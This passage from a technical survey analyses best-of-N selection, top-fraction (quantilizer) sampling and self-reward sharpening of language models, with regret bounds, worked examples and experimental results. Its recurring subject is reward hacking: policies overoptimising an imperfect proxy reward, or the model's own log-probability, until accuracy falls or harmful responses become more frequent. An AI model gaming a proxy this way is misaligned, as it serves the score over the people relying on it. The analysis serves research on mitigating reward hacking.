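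The theorem also takes the pairwise error as given. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, point out that this line of theory assumes a reward model of known accuracy and does not derive that accuracy from a finite set of human judgments. They study this missing step for binary rewards, with a reference policy that is right at least some fixed fraction of the time. Their procedure learns to compare two responses, then runs a tournament among the candidates. They prove that reliable selection can be learned exactly when a measure of the complexity of the possible reward functions is finite. This measure is the largest number of response pairs for which either response in each pair could be the good one and the other bad, in every combination across the pairs. The result fits the emphasis on comparisons, but it does not establish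 how small a real reward model's pairwise error is.

### The limit for every algorithm

Sriraman and Block prove a matching lower bound. It covers every algorithm in the sample-and-evaluate model and every reference policy under which each single response has negligible probability, a fair description of long text. For any $\varepsilon<1/2$ there are a true reward, a proxy with pairwise error at most $\varepsilon$, and a comparator for which the algorithm's regret is at least a constant times

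$$\inf_{M\ge1}\big\{M\varepsilon+\mathcal E_M(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big\}.$$

The construction uses a proxy that gives every response the same score. For any algorithm, at least half of the reference policy's probability lies on responses that the algorithm returns at most twice as often as the reference policy. From this half, choose a set $A$ with reference probability $\varepsilon$, and let the true reward be 1 on $A$ and 0 elsewhere. The pairwise error is $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$, because every comparison between $A$ and the rest is a tie under the proxy but not under the true reward. The algorithm returns a response from $A$ with probability at most $2\varepsilon$, while a comparator that favours $A$ by a factor of $M$ returns one with probability $M\varepsilon$. The regret is half the difference between these probabilities. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $M=20$, the comparator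 returns a response from $A$ 20% of the time and the algorithm at most 2% of the time, so the regret is at least 0.09.

Since $M$ can be any number from 4 up to $1/\varepsilon$, this shows that the upper bound for best-of-N is tight at every level of coverage, up to constants and the logarithm. Best-of-N is optimal only in this sense, which compares each algorithm on its own worst problem and assumes a well-chosen $N$. On a particular prompt, another rule may still do several times better.

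Best-of-N also uses close to the minimum number of samples. Suppose the proxy is perfect and a fraction $1/M$ of responses are good. A batch of $N$ contains no good response with probability $(1-1/M)^N$, and when this happens the expected win rate falls by $1/2$. For $M=100$, any algorithm needs at least 230 samples to bring the regret down to 0.05.

The lower bounds of Huang and colleagues do not carry over to this setting because they depend on rare responses with unusually high or low rewards. Suppose one response in 10,000 is worth 100 and all the others are worth about 1. A policy that returns the rare response 1% of the time roughly doubles the average reward, but its win rate rises by only half a percentage point, because a win counts the same however large the difference in reward. The rarer a response is, the larger the proxy's error on it can be for the same average squared error.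 The full size of that error can affect average reward, while its effect on win rate is capped.

An algorithm with only a bound on ranking mistakes cannot, in the worst case, do better than $\sqrt{C\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}}$, and best-of-N already achieves this. The benchmark has changed, but best-of-N is no better at avoiding bad responses than before.

### Choosing at random from the top fraction

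Best-of-N is optimal only at the right $N$, since the term $N\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ keeps growing. The remedy of Sriraman and Block starts, like the chi-squared method, from a penalised objective:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r]-R_{\max}\,\mathcal E_M(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The best policy is the reference policy restricted to the top $1/M$ of responses by proxy reward. A response incurs no penalty until its probability exceeds a cap of $M$ times its reference probability. Each unit of probability above the cap incurs a penalty of $R_{\max}$, and moving a unit from one response to another gains at most $R_{\max}$, so exceeding the cap never helps. Below the cap only the proxy reward matters, so the best policy raises the highest-scoring response to the cap, then the next one, and continues until the probabilities sum to one. These responses have a total reference probability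 of $1/M$.

In practice, the rule draws $N$ responses, keeps the best $N/M$ (rounded up), and returns one of those at random. With $N=200$ and $M=10$, it picks at random from the best 20. When $N$ is no larger than $M$, it keeps only one response, so it is the same as best-of-N. It needs no threshold estimate or rejection sampling, and the scale of the scores doesn't affect it.

The guarantee follows from the same three-part proof. The rule returns no response more than $M$ times as often as the reference policy does, however large $N$ is, so the last part now costs $M\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ instead of $N\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$. The regret is at most a constant times

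$$\mathcal E_M(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+M\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}+\frac1N.$$

The rule is therefore scaling-monotonic. The $1/N$ term depends on proxy scores rarely being tied. For a more general case, Sriraman and Block prove a term that shrinks more slowly, $\sqrt{M/N}$, which still applies when there are many ties.

A developer still has to choose $M$, and the best value depends on the pairwise error and the comparator, neither of which anyone knows exactly. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-N to remain the usual method wherever a drop at large $N$ is not a concern.

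### Win rates in the three-response example

Against a random draw from the reference policy, the good response wins 95.5% of comparisons by true reward, the mediocre one 46% and the flawed one 0.5%, counting ties as half. The win rate of best-of-N is therefore

$$0.95\times0.99^N-0.495\times0.9^N+0.005.$$

It peaks at about 0.72 at $N=18$, almost the same $N$ at which average true reward peaks.

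With $M=10$, the top tenth of responses consists of exactly the good and the flawed ones. Choosing at random from it gives the good response 90% of the time and the flawed one 10% of the time. The average true reward is 0.90 and the win rate is about 0.86. These are the values for an unlimited number of samples, and a finite batch comes close only slowly:

| $N$ | Win rate of best-of-N | Win rate with the top tenth |
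|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.84 |
| Unlimited | 0.005 | 0.86 |

The approach is slow because the cut-off falls at the edge of the mediocre responses, which all have the same score. A batch of 100 often has fewer than ten good and flawed responses combined, so mediocre ones fill the remaining places.

The comparator that always gives the good response has a win rate of 0.955, so best-of-N at its best $N$ has a regret of about 0.23, and the top-tenth rule has a regret of 0.095. This is consistent with the theorem that best-of-N is optimal, because the theorem holds only up to constants and logarithms, and a factor of 2.4 is well within that margin. With the constants from the proof, the upper bound on best-of-N's regret on this prompt is at least 0.62 for every $N$ and $M$.

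The top-tenth rule does better because its sharp cut-off excludes the mediocre responses without favouring the flawed one over the good one. Best-of-N, even at its peak, returns a mediocre response 15% of the time and a flawed one 17% of the time, and changing $N$ makes one less common only by making the other more common. Part of the advantage comes from $M=10$ fitting this prompt perfectly. With $M=5$ the win rate is 0.66, and with $M=100$ the rule always returns the flawed response. With enough samples, any $M$ from about 7 to 24 beats best-of-N at its peak.

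### Where the chi-squared penalty does worse

The chi-squared policy is only slightly behind in the example, with a win rate of 0.84 at the best $\beta$. The difference becomes large if the good response's proxy reward drops from 0.9 to 0.55. The order of the scores is unchanged, so the pairwise error is still 0.0198, and best-of-N and the top-tenth rule return what they did before. But the chi-squared policy weights responses by how far they score above its threshold. With the threshold at 0.5, the flawed response is 0.5 above it and the good one only 0.05. The policy then returns the flawed response 53% of the time, and its win rate is about 0.455. A higher threshold lowers the win rate further. A lower one gives the mediocre response weight again and moves the win rate towards 0.5, the value for a single sample. No $\beta$ gives a win rate above 0.5.

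Sriraman and Block use the same kind of three-response problem to prove that, for any constant $c$, there is a problem on which the chi-squared policy with its best $\beta$ has at least $c$ times the win-rate regret of the top-fraction policy with its best $M$. They construct this problem by moving the good response's score close to the mediocre one's and making the flawed response rarer.

This is consistent with the chi-squared method being optimal for average reward. Lowering the good response's score raises the proxy's mean squared error from 0.0109 to about 0.028, which also weakens the guarantee of Huang and colleagues. Their method relies on the sizes of the scores, which is sensible if the reward model's errors are small in absolute terms. A reward model trained only on comparisons may rank responses well but get the gaps between their scores badly wrong, in which case the top-fraction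 rule is safer.

### Other opponents

A developer may care more about beating a competitor's model than about beating the reference policy. Sriraman and Block extend both guarantees to any opponent that gives no response more than $L$ times as often as the reference policy does. The extended guarantee for best-of-N multiplies the term $N\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ by $L$. The one for the top-fraction rule multiplies both main terms by $L$ and replaces $1/N$ with $\sqrt{M/N}$. The slower rate is needed because many of the opponent's responses may score near the cut-off, where a small error in the cut-off's position changes many comparisons. Ignoring constants, reducing this term to 0.1 with $M=10$ takes 1,000 samples instead of 10.

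The condition on $L$ is hard to meet, because a stronger model will often write texts that the reference policy would almost never write, which makes $L$ enormous. Sriraman and Block reject bounded ratios as unrealistic for the comparator but need them for the opponent, which is a little awkward. They say that a weaker condition could replace this one, and leave open whether the factor $L$ is necessary.

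A fixed opponent is also a problem when preferences are inconsistent. A group of people can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and then no reward function describes their choices. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) handles this by judging a policy against its strongest opponent. Its algorithm draws $N$ responses, has a preference model compare every pair, and finds a mixture of the responses that, according to that model, none of them beats more than half the time. The true win rate of the strongest opponent exceeds one half by at most $1.5\,\varepsilon\,C_{\text{uni}}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the root-mean-square error of the preference model. The paper also proves that no algorithm can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

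However, $C_{\text{uni}}$ is the largest coverage coefficient any policy can have, which equals one over the probability of the rarest possible response. It is 100 in the three-response example and enormous for a page of text. The guarantee against every possible opponent is therefore much weaker than the guarantee for win rate against the reference policy.

### What win rate leaves out

The main objection to this view is that win rate does not measure how bad a bad response is. Suppose the flawed response in the example has a true reward of −100 instead of 0, perhaps because it is dangerous medical advice. The pairwise error and all the win rates stay the same, so the top-tenth rule is still the best method considered here by win rate. But the average true reward falls to −0.46 for a single sample and to −9.1 for the top-tenth rule, because the rule returns the flawed response ten times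 as often as a single sample does.

Win rate is similarly insensitive to differences among very good responses, even when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the best 1% of responses have rewards near 1, the rest have rewards near 0, and the proxy ranks everything correctly except that it shuffles the top 2%. The pairwise error is only 0.0002. Compared with drawing from the top 1%, drawing at random from the top 2% lowers the win rate by only half a percentage point but halves the average reward. Sriraman and Block acknowledge this limitation and prove a stronger version of it. If rewards can be arbitrarily large, then for any algorithm the regret in average reward can also be arbitrarily large, even when the pairwise error and the $\mathcal E_M$ divergence are both close to zero.

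The top-fraction rule offers some protection against rare disasters, and Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it for that purpose in 2015. She suggested that an AI system pick a random action from the top few percent of a trusted distribution, such as the actions a human might take, instead of the single best one, and she called such a system a quantilizer. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a system that picks from the top 10% has an expected harm of at most ten times that of the trusted distribution, no matter which actions are harmful or how harmful they are, and no other strategy with the same guarantee does better. So for language models, the top-fraction rule multiplies the reference policy's expected harm by at most $M$, while best-of-N can multiply it by up to $N$.

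How much a tenfold increase in the probability of a disastrous response matters depends on the reference policy. If the probability starts at one in a billion, the increase hardly matters. If it starts at 1%, as in the example, it rises to 10%. A developer who cares about such cases has to make them rare in the reference policy or build a reward model that detects them, because a policy can have a high win rate whether or not it often produces disastrous responses.

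## The view that self-improvement is sharpening

The results so far assume a reward model that developers trained on outside judgments. Sharpening instead scores responses by the language model's own confidence in them, which is called a self-reward. The simplest self-reward is the log-probability that the model gives to a response. Selecting responses by such a score, or training on it, often makes models more accurate, which is puzzling because the score contains no outside information about which answers are right.

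### Why a model can improve on its own output

The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that processing a model's outputs cannot yield more information about the right answers than the model already contained. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang and colleagues accept this and argue that the gain from self-improvement is computational. The model's weights already determine which response is most probable. Computing the probability of a given response is quick, but finding the most probable one means searching a set that grows exponentially with response length.

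Finding a model's most probable response has been proved NP-hard even for a simple family of models, meaning that it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check. In the proof, the model first writes a string of coin flips, which divide the points of a graph into two groups. It then writes closing tokens whose probability rises with the number of edges between the groups. Writing or scoring such a string is fast, but finding the most probable one means finding the division with the most edges between groups, which is a classic NP-hard problem called max-cut. This worst-case result shows that finding the most probable response can be harder than scoring one, but it doesn't show that this is true for ordinary mathematics questions.

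The selection step is essential. Suppose a developer trains a model on plain samples from its own distribution. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) points out that the expected update is then zero:

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y)\big]=\nabla_\theta\sum_y p_\theta(y)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

In the paper's experiments, a standard self-training loop sharpened the model anyway. Most of the effect came from training on each batch twice, and the rest from a sampler that cut off improbable tokens. With exact sampling and a single pass over each batch, the model's entropy stayed flat. Best-of-N selection by log-probability, by contrast, is designed to favour the more probable responses.

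### The definition of a sharpened model

Let $y^*(x)$ be the most probable response to prompt $x$ under the reference policy, and let $\mu$ be the distribution of prompts. Huang and colleagues call a model $\hat\pi$ $(\epsilon,\delta)$-sharpened if

$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big[\hat\pi(y^*(x)\mid x)\ge1-\delta\big]\ge1-\epsilon.$$

With $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.4$, for example, the model must give the most probable response at least 60% of the time on at least 90% of prompts. If several responses tie for most probable, the 60% applies to their combined probability.

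There is little practical need to push $\delta$ far below one half, because greedy decoding is certain to find a unique best response whose probability exceeds one half. Greedy decoding takes the most probable next token at every step. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. If that product exceeds one half, so does every factor, so each token in the response is the most probable one at its step and greedy decoding picks it.

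Greedy decoding can miss the most likely response when that response has a probability below one half. In an example adapted from *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025), there are three possible two-token responses: ab with probability 0.44, and ba and bb with 0.28 each. Greedy decoding misses ab because it starts with b, the first token of 56% of responses.

Correctness is not part of the definition of sharpening. The definition assumes that the most probable response is good, which is an empirical claim about a given model and task.

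### Two ways to train a sharpened model

Huang and colleagues analyse two training methods. One is best-of-N distillation, which samples $N$ responses to each of $n$ prompts and fine-tunes the model on the highest-log-probability response to each.

The alternative is reinforcement learning, with log-probability as the reward and a KL penalty. Putting this reward into the formula for the tilted policy gives

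$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\Big(\tfrac1\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\Big)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{1+1/\beta}.$$

If one response is twice as probable as another under the reference policy, it becomes four times as probable at $\beta=1$ and 16 times as probable at $\beta=1/3$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, all the probability moves to $y^*$.

Raising a model's probabilities to a power $\alpha$ gives what Karan and Du call the power distribution. They sample from it approximately, without any training. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) points out that the reinforcement learning method has the same target, with $\alpha=1+1/\beta$.

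Lowering the sampling temperature favours probable text with less computation, but it applies the power to one token at a time. In the two-token example with $\alpha=2$, low-temperature sampling returns ab 38% of the time, compared with 55% for the power distribution. The power distribution gives ab more weight because a leads to a single probable response, while b leads to two less probable ones. Tomihari and Sato proved that the difference depends on the entropy of what can follow each token, so no rule that uses only the next-token probabilities can reproduce the power distribution in general.

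### How many samples sharpening needs

Huang and colleagues measure how well the reference policy covers $y^*$ with

$$C_{\text{cov}}=\mathbb E_{x\sim\mu}\left[\frac1{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right].$$

When the best response is unique, this is the coverage coefficient of a comparator that always returns it, averaged over prompts.

On a single prompt, best-of-N returns $y^*$ with probability at least $1-\rho$ once $N\ge\log(1/\rho)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^*\mid x)$.

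Training a model that works on new prompts takes more. Let $\Pi$ be the class of models that the training can produce, with $\log|\Pi|$ as the measure of its size. Huang and colleagues proved that, for some classes with coverage of order $C$, any algorithm in the sample-and-evaluate model needs at least about

$$\frac{C\log|\Pi|}{\epsilon^2}$$

samples in total, up to logarithmic factors, to give the best response more than half the probability on all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of prompts.

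In the proof, almost all prompts are trivial. A fraction of order $\epsilon$ are hard, and each of these has about $C/\epsilon$ responses. One response is about twice as probable as any other, and the others are nearly equally probable. The average coverage stays near $C$ because hard prompts are rare. Finding the exceptional response takes about $C/\epsilon$ draws. An algorithm that draws the same number of responses for every prompt uses most of its draws on trivial prompts, which multiplies the total number of draws by another $1/\epsilon$.

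The fine-tuning method matches this bound for constant $\delta$, again up to logarithms. The fraction of prompts on which it fails is at most a constant times

$$\frac{\log|\Pi|}{\delta n}+\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\log(2/\delta)}{N}.$$

The first term is the error from learning to imitate the selected responses on only $n$ prompts. The second term bounds the fraction of prompts whose best response $y^*$ is too rare to find reliably in $N$ draws. By Markov's inequality, $1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^*\mid x)$ exceeds $N/\log(2/\delta)$ on at most this fraction of prompts. On all other prompts, the $N$ draws miss $y^*$ with probability at most $\delta/2$. With $C_{\text{cov}}=10$ and $\delta=0.5$, keeping the second term at 0.1 requires $N\approx139$.

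Adaptive sampling needs fewer draws because it stops early on easy prompts. Let $\hat p$ be the highest probability of any response drawn so far. The algorithm stops once it has made $\log(2/\delta)/\hat p$ draws. With $\delta=0.5$, it stops after five draws if it has found a response with probability 0.3, but continues to 139 if the best so far has probability 0.01. Because $\hat p$ never exceeds the probability of $y^*$, the algorithm always makes enough draws to find $y^*$ with probability at least $1-\delta/2$. The total number of draws then grows like $1/\epsilon$ instead of $1/\epsilon^2$, and Huang and colleagues proved that this rate is the best possible for adaptive algorithms.

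Reinforcement learning also requires the best response to be at least $1+\gamma$ times as probable as any other, for some margin $\gamma>0$. Suppose the two most probable responses have probabilities 0.100 and 0.099. Best-of-N picks the more probable one whenever both are in the batch. The power distribution needs an exponent of about 229 to make the first ten times as probable as the second, which means $\beta\approx0.004$. The version that Huang and colleagues analyse draws only two responses per prompt, but its sample bound grows like $1/(\gamma\delta\epsilon)^2$ and requires a stronger coverage condition. A variant with active exploration can avoid the dependence on coverage if the class of models has enough structure.

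Both guarantees also assume that the class $\Pi$ contains the sharpened policy, which it may not. Huang and colleagues describe a two-token model in which two possible first tokens have identical internal features, so every model in the class must give them equal probability. One of them leads to the most probable response and the other to many improbable ones. Training therefore cannot raise the probability of the best response above one half, a limit that does not apply to selecting at inference time.

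A larger doubt concerns $C_{\text{cov}}$ itself. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.95, has a probability of about one in 28,500. Huang and colleagues relax the requirement by also accepting responses that are almost as probable as $y^*$. They also cite evidence that language models usually produce a correct answer within a moderate number of attempts. But that evidence includes correct answers in any wording, while $C_{\text{cov}}$ depends on the probability of the single most probable text. For long answers, a batch of 50 is likely to contain a response that is more probable than usual but not the most probable one.

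### The 2024 experiments

In 2024, Huang and colleagues tested selection by log-probability on small models such as Phi-3.5-Mini, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B, and on GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. They sampled up to 50 responses per question and returned the most probable one. The tasks included school and competition mathematics, logic puzzles and multiple-choice science questions.

This beat ordinary sampling for every combination of model and task. The results against greedy decoding, which needs only one response, were more mixed. Each model improved on at least one dataset, and each dataset had at least one model that improved. The gains usually levelled off around $N=10$ to 20.

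In some cases accuracy fell as $N$ grew, for two reasons. The log-probabilities of weak models, such as Llama 3.2 3B, were a poor guide to correctness. Selection also favoured short responses, which leave out useful reasoning, because their probability is a product of fewer factors below one. This happened with GPT-3.5 on GSM8k, a set of elementary school mathematics problems.

They then fine-tuned on the selected responses for four promising combinations of model and task. Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy rose 19.2% relative to greedy decoding on MATH, a set of competition problems, 12.5% on ProntoQA, a set of true-or-false logic questions, and only 1.8% on GSM8k. Mistral 7B gained 8.9% on MATH, with an uncertainty of 5.6 points. These figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the best checkpoint of each run. Even so, the fine-tuned Phi-3.5-Mini did not quite match best-of-50 selection.

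### Replications in 2025 and 2026

Karan and Du's sampler repeatedly regenerates a draft from a random point onward and accepts or rejects the new ending according to its probability. With $\alpha=4$, models of up to 7 billion parameters came close to the accuracy of reinforcement learning with checked answers on mathematics and exceeded it on some other tasks. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) kept these gains and cut the sampling delay more than tenfold.

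Tomihari and Sato repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. They also trained a copy of the model on power-sampled answers to 500 other problems, without any external reward. The last column shows accuracy after selecting among four samples by average log-probability per token.

| Model and sampling method | Single sample | Selected from four |
|---|---|---|
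| Base, ordinary sampling | 50.8% | 68.0% |
| Base, temperature 0.25 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Base, power sampling | 71.4% | 74.2% |
| Trained, ordinary sampling | 64.3% | 76.4% |
| Trained, temperature 0.25 | 72.2% | 76.8% |

Lowering the temperature accounts for most of the gain in single-sample accuracy, and power sampling has no advantage after selection. As a control, Tomihari and Sato ran the same methods on a network with random weights. Power sampling raised the network's average log-probability too, but accuracy stayed at zero.

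Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, question whether the power distribution is a good target. They found that existing samplers do not reach it with realistic amounts of computation and act more like a search for probable text. They therefore trained models to match the distribution with $\alpha=4$ more faithfully. This gave their best result on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 78.4% on MATH500 compared with 75.4% for low-temperature sampling. On the base version of the same model, training collapsed into overly short answers. Tomihari and Sato trained on output from Karan and Du's approximate sampler, which may have prevented this collapse.

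The same study shows that the form of the self-reward matters. On the base model, low-temperature sampling scored 63.1%. Selecting among such samples by total log-probability scored 62.6%, while selecting by average log-probability per token scored 67.2%. For Phi-3.5-Mini, both rules scored 43.8%, two points above low-temperature sampling, but on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, both did slightly worse than low-temperature sampling. So later work confirms that selecting probable responses often helps, but the gains are uneven, and lowering the temperature provides much of the improvement over ordinary sampling.

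### When the most probable response is wrong

Total log-probability has another weakness, unrelated to length. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time, spread over 60 wordings with a probability of 1% each. It gives one particular wrong answer 5% of the time, always in the same words. The other 35% consists of many different wrong answers, each very rare.

The most probable response is wrong and has a probability of 5%, compared with 1% for a correct response. Best-of-N by log-probability returns this wrong response whenever it is in the batch, so the chance of a right answer is $0.95^N-0.35^N$. Majority voting, also known as self-consistency, extracts the final answer from each response and returns the most common one. The table shows how often each rule is right, with ties in the vote broken at random.

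| $N$ | Highest log-probability | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 81% | 74% |
| 10 | 60% | over 99% |
| 50 | 8% | almost 100% |

Selecting by log-probability helps at first because it eliminates the rare wrong answers. Beyond $N=3$, more samples mainly increase the chance of drawing the common wrong wording. This is reward hacking with the model's own probability as the proxy reward.

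The power distribution has the same problem. If the rare answers have negligible weight, the right answer's share is 71% at $\alpha=2$ but only 9% at $\alpha=4$. Tomihari and Sato give a general formula for such changes. If $R(\alpha)$ is the average true reward under the power distribution $\pi_\alpha$, then

$$\frac{dR}{d\alpha}=\operatorname{Cov}_{y\sim\pi_\alpha}\big(r^*(x,y),\,\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

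More sharpening therefore helps exactly as long as better responses tend to be more probable among those the sharpened policy still produces. In the example, the covariance is positive at first because the rarest responses are all wrong, and it turns negative once sharpening has removed them.

Majority voting avoids the problem by using a different self-reward. It estimates the total probability of an answer $a$ over all the reasoning $z$ that leads to it:

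$$m(a\mid x)=\sum_z\pi_{\text{ref}}(z,a\mid x).$$

*Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin, 2026) argues that sharpening should act on this total. Raising the total to a power, instead of the probability of each full response, makes different routes to the same answer count together instead of competing. In the example, squaring the totals gives the right answer a share of 99%. As the power grows, only the answer with the largest total remains. Majority voting returns the same answer with enough samples.

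Voting requires an automatic way to tell whether two answers match. Two correct programs or proofs are rarely identical, so each sample may get only one vote. Arzhantsev and colleagues avoid this problem by sampling several chains of reasoning and then writing a single answer, choosing tokens that are probable after each chain. This method gave their best results on programming tasks and came close to majority voting on mathematics. It was also up to 38 times as fast as power sampling.

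Dividing log-probability by length corrects a different error, the bias of total log-probability toward short wordings. If the wrong wording has 10 tokens and each right one has 50, the average probability per token is about 0.74 for the wrong wording and 0.91 for the right ones, so the normalized score picks a right one. If all the wordings are equally long, dividing by length doesn't change which one is picked. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, length-normalized log-probability and majority voting generally produced larger gains than total log-probability.

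### What happens when training continues

A developer can keep training on a self-reward after the first gains. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studies reinforcement learning with several self-rewards and no answer key. For a majority-vote reward, it proves that the model converges to the reference policy restricted to responses with the initial majority answer, assuming that this answer stays in the majority and that each update makes it more probable. Unlike training on log-probability, training on this reward preserves the relative frequency of different wordings of that answer. In the example with 60 wordings, each right wording would end up with probability $1/60$.

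If the initial majority answer is wrong, the same process makes the model certain of that wrong answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proved a similar result. *Co-RL* (2026) worked out the case of two possible answers and an odd number of votes. In that case, the probability of the right answer rises towards one if it starts above one half and falls towards zero if it starts below.

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. With the majority-vote reward, accuracy at first kept pace with that of a model trained on the true answers, but then fell while the reward continued to rise. Changing the training settings only delayed the decline, and even the most stable settings led to collapse after about 1,000 steps.

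The form of the collapse depended on the self-reward:

- Rewarding the probability of the whole response made answers too short.
- Rewarding average log-probability per token made the text repetitive, because repeated phrases are easy to predict. Length normalization therefore replaces one bias with another.
- Majority voting declined more slowly, as did self-certainty, which measures how far the next-token probabilities are from uniform.

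They also trained the same model separately on 25 individual problems, with average log-probability as the reward. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's existing greedy answer, right or wrong. In the other three, the greedy answer changed between right and wrong.

This makes self-training look like pure amplification, but training on some problems can also change a model's answers to others. When He and colleagues trained a model on six problems where the highest-scoring response was mostly wrong, its answers to two unseen problems changed from wrong to right. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) explains such results at the level of a training batch. The effect of wrong votes depends on whether their errors push the model in a common direction, because unrelated errors largely cancel out.

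A common direction can also cause collapse. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) describes extreme cases in which a model ends up giving the same answer to every problem. In its experiments, removing the component that different problems share prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. Collapse was worse with larger training sets, which fits He and colleagues' finding that training on a small set of problems can be safe even when the model's majority answer to every problem is wrong at the start.

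## Which measures of distance and reward error predict reward hacking

The analyses of best-of-N disagree more about what to measure than about how the method behaves. Each chooses an objective, a measure of the reward model's error, and a measure of the distance between policies. Aminian and colleagues combine these in a fourth way, drawing on both sides of the dispute over average reward and win rate.

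| Analysis | Objective | Reward error | Distance or coverage | Verdict on best-of-N | As $N$ grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beirami, Gui, Yang and their colleagues | Proxy reward or win rate for a given KL divergence | None | KL divergence | Nearly optimal, most clearly for win rate | Proxy reward keeps rising |
| Huang and colleagues | Average true reward | Mean squared error | Coverage coefficient | Suboptimal without uniform coverage | Error term grows like $\sqrt N$ |
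| Sriraman and Block | True win rate | Pairwise error | $\mathcal E_M$ divergence | Optimal up to a logarithm at the right $N$ | Error term grows like $N$ |
| Aminian and colleagues | Average calibrated reward | Tilted error | Rarity of the top responses | Good with an accurate proxy, worse than a smoothed version with a poor one | Bound falls to a fixed limit |

### Calibrated rewards

A response's calibrated reward is the probability that it beats a random response from the reference policy, with ties counted as half. It depends only on the order of the original scores. A policy's average calibrated true reward is its win rate against the reference policy. Aminian and colleagues therefore have the same objective as Sriraman and Block, but they still use a squared measure of error.

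In the three-response example, calibration gives these values:

| Response | Calibrated true reward | Calibrated proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mediocre | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Good | 0.955 | 0.945 |
| Flawed | 0.005 | 0.995 |

The mean squared error of the calibrated proxy is 0.0099, half the pairwise error of 0.0198. It cannot exceed the pairwise error, because a response's calibrated error averages the mistakes in its comparisons, and squaring a number below one makes it smaller.

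Calibration also removes much of the conflict over the chi-squared penalty. In the earlier variant of the example, where the good response's raw score falls from 0.9 to 0.55, no $\beta$ gives the chi-squared policy a win rate above 0.5. That drop doesn't change the calibrated scores, and a chi-squared policy that uses them with a threshold of 0.45 has a win rate of 0.85, compared with 0.86 for the top-tenth rule. A developer can estimate calibrated scores by ranking a batch of responses to the same prompt. Aminian and colleagues used batches of 256.

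### The tilted error and the regret bounds

For soft best-of-N with inverse temperature $b$, Aminian and colleagues measure the proxy's error by

$$\varepsilon_b^2=\frac1b\log\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[e^{\,b\,(r^*(x,y)-\hat r(x,y))^2}\Big],$$

where both rewards are calibrated. As $b$ approaches zero, this tilted error becomes the mean squared error. As $b$ grows, it approaches the square of the largest error on any response. In the example, $\varepsilon_b$ rises from 0.10 at $b=0$ to 0.41 at $b=5$, 0.72 at $b=10$ and 0.99 in the limit, because the flawed response gets more and more weight.

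Let $1/C^*$ be the reference probability of the responses with the highest true reward, and $1/\hat C$ that of the responses with the highest proxy reward. Against a comparator that always gives a truly best response, the regret of soft best-of-N is at most

$$\varepsilon_b\big(\sqrt{\hat C}+\sqrt{C^*}\big)+\sqrt{2\log\Big(1+\frac{\hat C-1}{N}\Big)}+\frac{\log C^*}{b}.$$

The proof goes from the comparator to soft best-of-N through two tilted policies. Replacing the comparator with a policy tilted by the true reward adds the last term of the bound. Replacing that policy with one tilted by the proxy reward adds the first term, and approximating the proxy-tilted policy with only $N$ samples adds the middle term.

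Letting $b$ go to infinity gives the bound for plain best-of-N:

$$\varepsilon_\infty\big(\sqrt{\hat C}+\sqrt{C^*}\big)+\sqrt{2\log\Big(1+\frac{\hat C-1}{N}\Big)}.$$

This stays finite as $N$ grows because best-of-N converges to the response with the highest proxy score. The proof by Huang and colleagues uses only the fact that no response becomes more than $N$ times as likely. But best-of-N also can't make any response more than $\hat C$ times as likely, so $\min\{N,\hat C\}$ can replace $N$ in their error term, which would then stop growing too, at $N=100$ in the example. For long text, $\hat C$ may be so large that the correction makes no difference at any practical $N$.

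For large $N$, the soft bound is the smaller one when

$$\frac{\log C^*}{b}<(\varepsilon_\infty-\varepsilon_b)\big(\sqrt{\hat C}+\sqrt{C^*}\big).$$

This happens when the proxy is usually right but badly wrong somewhere. With a perfect proxy, smoothing only adds the term $\log C^*/b$.

The comparison is weaker evidence for smoothing than it looks. In a numerical example from Aminian and colleagues, 5% of responses are correct, the proxy mislabels 5% of responses, and $N=256$. Their bound is about 9.3 for best-of-N and about 5.2 for soft best-of-N at the best $b$, but regret cannot exceed 1. The proof also bounds the proxy's errors by the mean squared error, then replaces that with the tilted error, which is never smaller. Without this replacement, $\varepsilon_0$ takes the place of both $\varepsilon_b$ and $\varepsilon_\infty$, the bound for best-of-N drops to about 2.4, and smoothing no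 longer improves it.

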